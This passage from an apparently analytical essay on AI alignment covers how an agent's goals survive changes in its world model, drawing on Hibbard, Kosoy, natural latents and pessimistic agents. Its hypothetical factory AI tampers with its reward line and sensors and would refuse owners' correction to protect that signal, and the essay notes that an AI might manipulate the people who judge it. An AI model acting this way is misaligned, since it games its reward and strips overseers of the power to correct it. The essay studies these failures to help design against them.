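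One of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent would leave its sensors alone. A switch keeps its position for four steps and then moves to on or off at random. The agent sees the switch through a sensor, which it can force to show anything, and earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. If it leaves the sensor alone, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, an average of 0.875. If it keeps overriding the sensor, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent tampered with its sensor because its utility depended on the sensor's reading, whereas the utility of Hibbard's agent depends on the switch in its model, so faking the reading only loses it information. Hibbard notes that in a world without chance events, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything and would have no further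 need to observe it.

The matching step is less well supported. In Hibbard's other example, the description is "the environment variable" that the agent does not observe, and it works because the learned model contains exactly one. If there were none, or two, the agent might fail or keep learning in case a match appeared. Hibbard accepts that descriptions build in assumptions about the world, and he expects designers to make valid assumptions about physical environments, but he doesn't provide the matching algorithm. A short phrase can pick out one variable among three, but a superintelligence's model of the factory could contain thousands of structures that fit a photograph of a bearing, including images in the cameras' memory.

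A match can also move. Hibbard observes that descriptions may attach themselves to different structures as the agent goes on learning. He also proves that an agent will not choose to change its utility function, provided that its discount rate is constant, nothing outside can read or alter its program, and it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The proof covers changes that the agent evaluates by looking ahead. It doesn't cover improvements to the model, which the agent makes by looking back at its observations. So an agent that would refuse any edit to the words "sound bearing" could still start pursuing something else because a better model had given the words a new match. (Hibbard doesn't draw this conclusion, which comes from combining his two points.)

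### Rewards defined by experiments

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, avoids the matching step. Her agent doesn't perceive its reward but can estimate it by an experiment that may be costly.

She first explains why designers can't simply attach rewards to the states of a model. If two states carry different rewards but no experiment could tell them apart, no agent could learn which actions earn more. It would be like caring whether a Flying Spaghetti Monster exists when the world looks the same either way.

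Kosoy therefore identifies each state with a list of the probabilities of every observation after every possible course of action. Two models may share no concepts, but their states all have such lists, so a reward function defined on the lists applies to both models without a translation map. She also requires the reward of a mixture of two lists to be the same mixture of their rewards, because the agent can't distinguish a mixed state from a lottery between the two. She then proves that every continuous reward function that meets this condition corresponds to an experiment. If the agent could repeat the experiment from the same state, the average result would equal that state's reward.

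Her illustration is an agent that makes paperclips from scrap metal in a closed box, using levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to see the metal, but this makes the machinery inside lurch and spoils the work. The agent therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and make paperclips it can't see.

Kosoy leaves open how to get from a goal in one ontology to a reward function of this kind. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose the factory AI can make one check on a crate, with either a camera or a scale, and each reports "full" or "empty". A state is then a pair (p, q), where p is the probability that the camera would report "full" and q the probability that the scale would. The old ontology contains only full crates, (1, 1), worth 1, and empty crates, (0, 0), worth 0. Every function of the form

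wp + (1 − w)q

fits both. Then the AI learns to tape a picture over the lens, which produces the state (1, 0). This state is worth w, and nothing in the old goal determines w. Kosoy considers choosing the function that varies least from state to state, but warns that there is usually more than one. Here every w from 0 to 1 ties. She also suggests choosing the function with the shortest description, which might depend on the camera alone.

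Her definition gives her approach a further weakness that she doesn't discuss. If the AI permanently altered every instrument that the experiment could use, an empty crate would have the same list of observable consequences as a full one, and so the same reward. Because the goal refers only to possible observations, it is independent of ontology, but the AI can again short-circuit it. It is still better than an ordinary reward signal, because the AI values what a proper check would find, and the designers can make that check thorough enough to include an inspection of the lens.

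### Concepts that another model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain the observations with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B.

Suppose somebody takes a coin from a box that holds equal numbers of two kinds. One kind lands heads 30 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. X₁ is a batch of 1,000 tosses, and X₂ is a second batch with the same coin. Alice's latent variable is the kind of coin. Bob has no concept of kinds and thinks about how the metal is distributed inside the coin.

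Alice's variable meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires the two batches to be independent once she knows the variable:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ_A) = P(X₁ | Λ_A) · P(X₂ | Λ_A).

If she knows the kind, the first batch tells her nothing more about the second. The second condition, redundancy, requires each batch to reveal the variable without the other:

H(Λ_A | X₁) = H(Λ_A | X₂) = 0,

where H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. (Before any tosses, Alice has one bit of uncertainty about the kind.) A batch with about 700 heads leaves practically no doubt, so the condition very nearly holds.

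Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that if Λ_A is natural, it is a function of any Λ_B that satisfies mediation. The first batch helps to predict the second because both depend on the kind of coin, and mediation requires Bob's variable to account for that whole connection. His description of the metal may contain much more than the kind of coin, but it must determine the kind, because otherwise the first batch would still help him predict the second.

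They also prove that no weaker condition is enough. Bob could choose the complete record of the first batch as his latent variable, since anyone who already has that record learns nothing more from the batch. He could also choose the complete record of the second batch. For Alice's variable to be a function of whichever variable Bob chooses, it must therefore be a function of each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

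The guarantee tolerates small errors. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation to within ε₁ bits and one batch leaves at most ε₂ bits of doubt about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂. For the two kinds of coin, with ε₁ = 0, the size of the batch makes all the difference:

| Tosses in each batch | Doubt left by one batch (bits) | Most that Bob's variable can leave (bits) |
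|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 100 | less than 0.0001 | less than 0.0002 |

The first row guarantees nothing, because there was only one bit of doubt to begin with. Wentworth and Lorell's worked example uses a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 tosses. The two results agree unless the bias is close to a half. Seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of doubt about the other's result, so the bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

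A goal about a natural latent can survive a new ontology, because the new model's variables determine the old one's. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be determined from any of its well-separated parts (redundancy), and given the temperature, the molecular details of those parts are nearly independent (mediation). This helps explain why the thermostat's goal survived the move away from classical atoms. Philosophers of reference dispute whether a word keeps its meaning through a revolution, but a programmer could check a model for mediation and redundancy. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but somebody still has to find it.

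### What the guarantee assumes

Alice and Bob must divide the observations in the same way and give exactly the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about everything else. Scientists usually adopt a new theory because it makes some different predictions, so the guarantee covers only the observations the old theory was right about.

An earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, explains why it may not be enough for two agents to assign nearly the same probabilities. In its example, a channel receives a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a million billion. By the usual measure their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, so evidence as strong as 50 heads in a row from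 a fair coin would convert either agent to the other's view. But the first agent's natural latent is a million-bit message, while the second's contains nothing. The post later adds a partial repair that uses a different latent, but its bound weakens as the number of observed variables grows.

One reader asked whether this was a fault. A single experiment can decide between two theories of how the brain works, and researchers who read about it ought to change their concepts. That is a fair description of an ontological revolution, and it suggests that no theorem about stable concepts should cover every case. The reader also thought that a realistic agent with two incompatible theories would keep a separate set of concepts for each and assign them probabilities.

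Many concepts aren't natural latents. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined from either set of observations alone and accounts for all the statistical dependence between the two sets.

### Reward before and after the short-circuit

Applying Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to the factory is an inference, since they don't discuss reward-seeking agents. Suppose each minute's work is either good or bad, with equal probability. The crate shows which, the monitoring computer records it in a log, and the line carries a 1 or a 0. Any one of the three reveals whether the work was good, and nothing else connects them. "The minute's score" is then a natural latent over any two of them. A new physics that predicted the same crates, logs and signals, and explained why they agree, would have to contain something that determined the score.

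Then the AI fixes the line at 1. The signal now leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the minute's work. The crate and the log may still agree. If they do, the quality of the work remains a natural latent over those two, and the theorem still protects the thing the owners care about. It no longer protects "reward" as a single concept that covers the work, the log and the signal, because the signal no longer varies with the other two.

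Designers might find the weakness before it matters. According to *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, a latent that stays natural over a mixture of situations however their weights change is also approximately natural over each situation alone. An AI that gives some probability to tampering has a mixture of this kind:

| Probability that the line is stuck at 1 | Doubt that the signal leaves about the work (bits) |
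|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1 |

When the probability of tampering is 1 per cent, the score still looks like a sound concept, and on data from years without tampering it looks perfect. Varying the probability exposes the problem, but the designers can do this only for a way of tampering they have already thought of.

An AI that cares only about the signal still needs to know when the line will fail. If the signal never changed, its value would trivially be a function of any variable, so the guarantee would hold but be empty. If the line fails in one minute out of a thousand, knowing which minutes those are takes only 0.011 bits of information a minute. A translation accurate to 0.12 bits, as in the example of the unknown bias, could lose all of it. At one failure in 100,000 minutes, the information falls to about 0.0002 bits a minute. The more secure the signal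 is, the more exact a translation has to be to preserve what the AI cares about.

### Acting on the worst plausible reading

Designers could instead accept that the goal is ambiguous and make the agent careful. Cohen and Hutter suggest this use for their pessimistic agent, which picks the plan with the best worst case across its most probable world models. In an informal appendix, they apply it to two models like those in the test with the sheet of paper. In the first, reward is the number someone enters at a keyboard, and in the second, it is how satisfied the operators are. The agent assigns tampering no more value than it has under the second model, which is presumably very little.

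Suppose honest work earns 0.7 in both models, while tampering earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. An agent that averages over the models tampers if it gives the first a probability above 0.7. The pessimist compares a worst case of 0 for tampering with 0.7 for honest work, and stays honest. But this works only if it considers the second model. If it considers models until they cover 95 per cent of its probability, and the second has only 3 per cent, it leaves that model out and tampers. Cohen and Hutter say they haven't settled the matter, and that reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

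Their safety proof indicates how much the agent would have to consider. For each kind of event that designers might fear, there is a gloomy copy of the true world model in which all reward stops for ever once the event happens. As long as the agent considers this copy, it won't cause the event by itself. If the models it considers cover a share β of its probability, and the gloomy copy starts with a weight of w, the chance that the protection ever fails is at most

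(1 − β)/w.

If w is one in 100,000, designers who want this chance to be at most 1 per cent need a β of 0.9999999. The agent must then find the best worst case over all but a ten-millionth of its probability. Cohen and Hutter say they gave up tractability to get their result, and they can only hope that workable approximations will keep some of the benefit.

The agent also misses opportunities, because it leaves exploration to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help taper off, but they can't say how long this takes. They expect it to do somewhat better than a human mentor, since people often overlook patterns that are 99 per cent certain to be real.

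Pessimism works less well when the ambiguity is about how to count reward. In Cohen and Hutter's design, every model predicts rewards on the same scale from 0 to 1, but steps and seconds have no common scale. The AI in the earlier example can spend its last energy on one machine at normal speed (A), one fast machine (B) or ten copies (C). With unscaled totals, the worst results are 100, 50 and 20, so a pessimistic AI chooses A. If it scales each reading so that the best option is worth 1, the worst results are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.04, so it chooses B. Pessimism rules out C both times, but it still depends on the same unsupported choice of scale as averaging did.

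### Leaving the goal open to correction

The remaining possibility is to let people settle the hard cases as they come up. The person who wanted a diamond can decide whether carbon-14 belongs in it, even though no fact about carbon-14 settles the question. If an AI's goal is to do what its owners want, and it treats their answers as evidence, as in value reinforcement learning, it has good reason to ask. Suppose it thinks its owners are equally likely to have meant steps, seconds on one machine or seconds summed over copies. If each reading is scaled so that its best option is worth 1, the AI's best choice without asking is option B, which is worth 0.58 on average. If it asks first, it can always choose the option worth 1. Asking therefore gains it 0.42 on average, so it should ask even if that takes considerable time or effort.

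The calculation is different for a saturated reward maximiser, which already gets the maximum reward of 1 a minute. Its owners would want to take back the line and give it 0.7 a minute for honest work, so it would lose about 158,000 points a year. They couldn't tempt it with a higher reward. If they promised to leave the line at 1 and change only the AI's goal, the AI would gain nothing, and its future self might stop guarding the line. The AI might trade for something that made the signal safer, such as a better power supply, but it would refuse any correction that put the line at risk.

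The AI's uncertainty about steps and seconds doesn't give it a reason to listen to its owners either. They can tell it which they had in mind, but its goal isn't about their intentions.

Designers therefore have to build in openness to correction before the AI can seize its signal. Kosoy sketches one way to do this, using an agent that consults an adviser and relies on the adviser's knowledge to avoid irreversible mistakes. If the adviser responds by moving to shut the agent down, and shutdown would be advisable under a permitted reward function, the agent helps. Creating another agent may also be irreversible, so the adviser has to approve that too. For an AI that could copy or redesign itself, this would extend the protection to its successors. Kosoy leaves the formal version to future work.

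An AI whose actions are judged by people may find it easier to change those people than to satisfy them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a utility function that judges outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If the judges are people as they were before the AI could influence them, the AI gains nothing by influencing them later. A change of ontology makes this harder, because people from before a revolution in physics may have no view on copies of a machine or branches of a universe, having never had to think about them. People from after the revolution may understand the question, but if the AI consults them, it again has a reason to shape their answers.

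People could sometimes answer without understanding the new physics. The owners don't need a theory of reward to choose between one fast machine for 50 seconds and ten slower ones for 20. The AI would have to tell them, in words they already use, what each option would do to the factory and the people in it. If those words can't describe an outcome, the owners have no better basis for judging it than the programmers who wrote the original goal.
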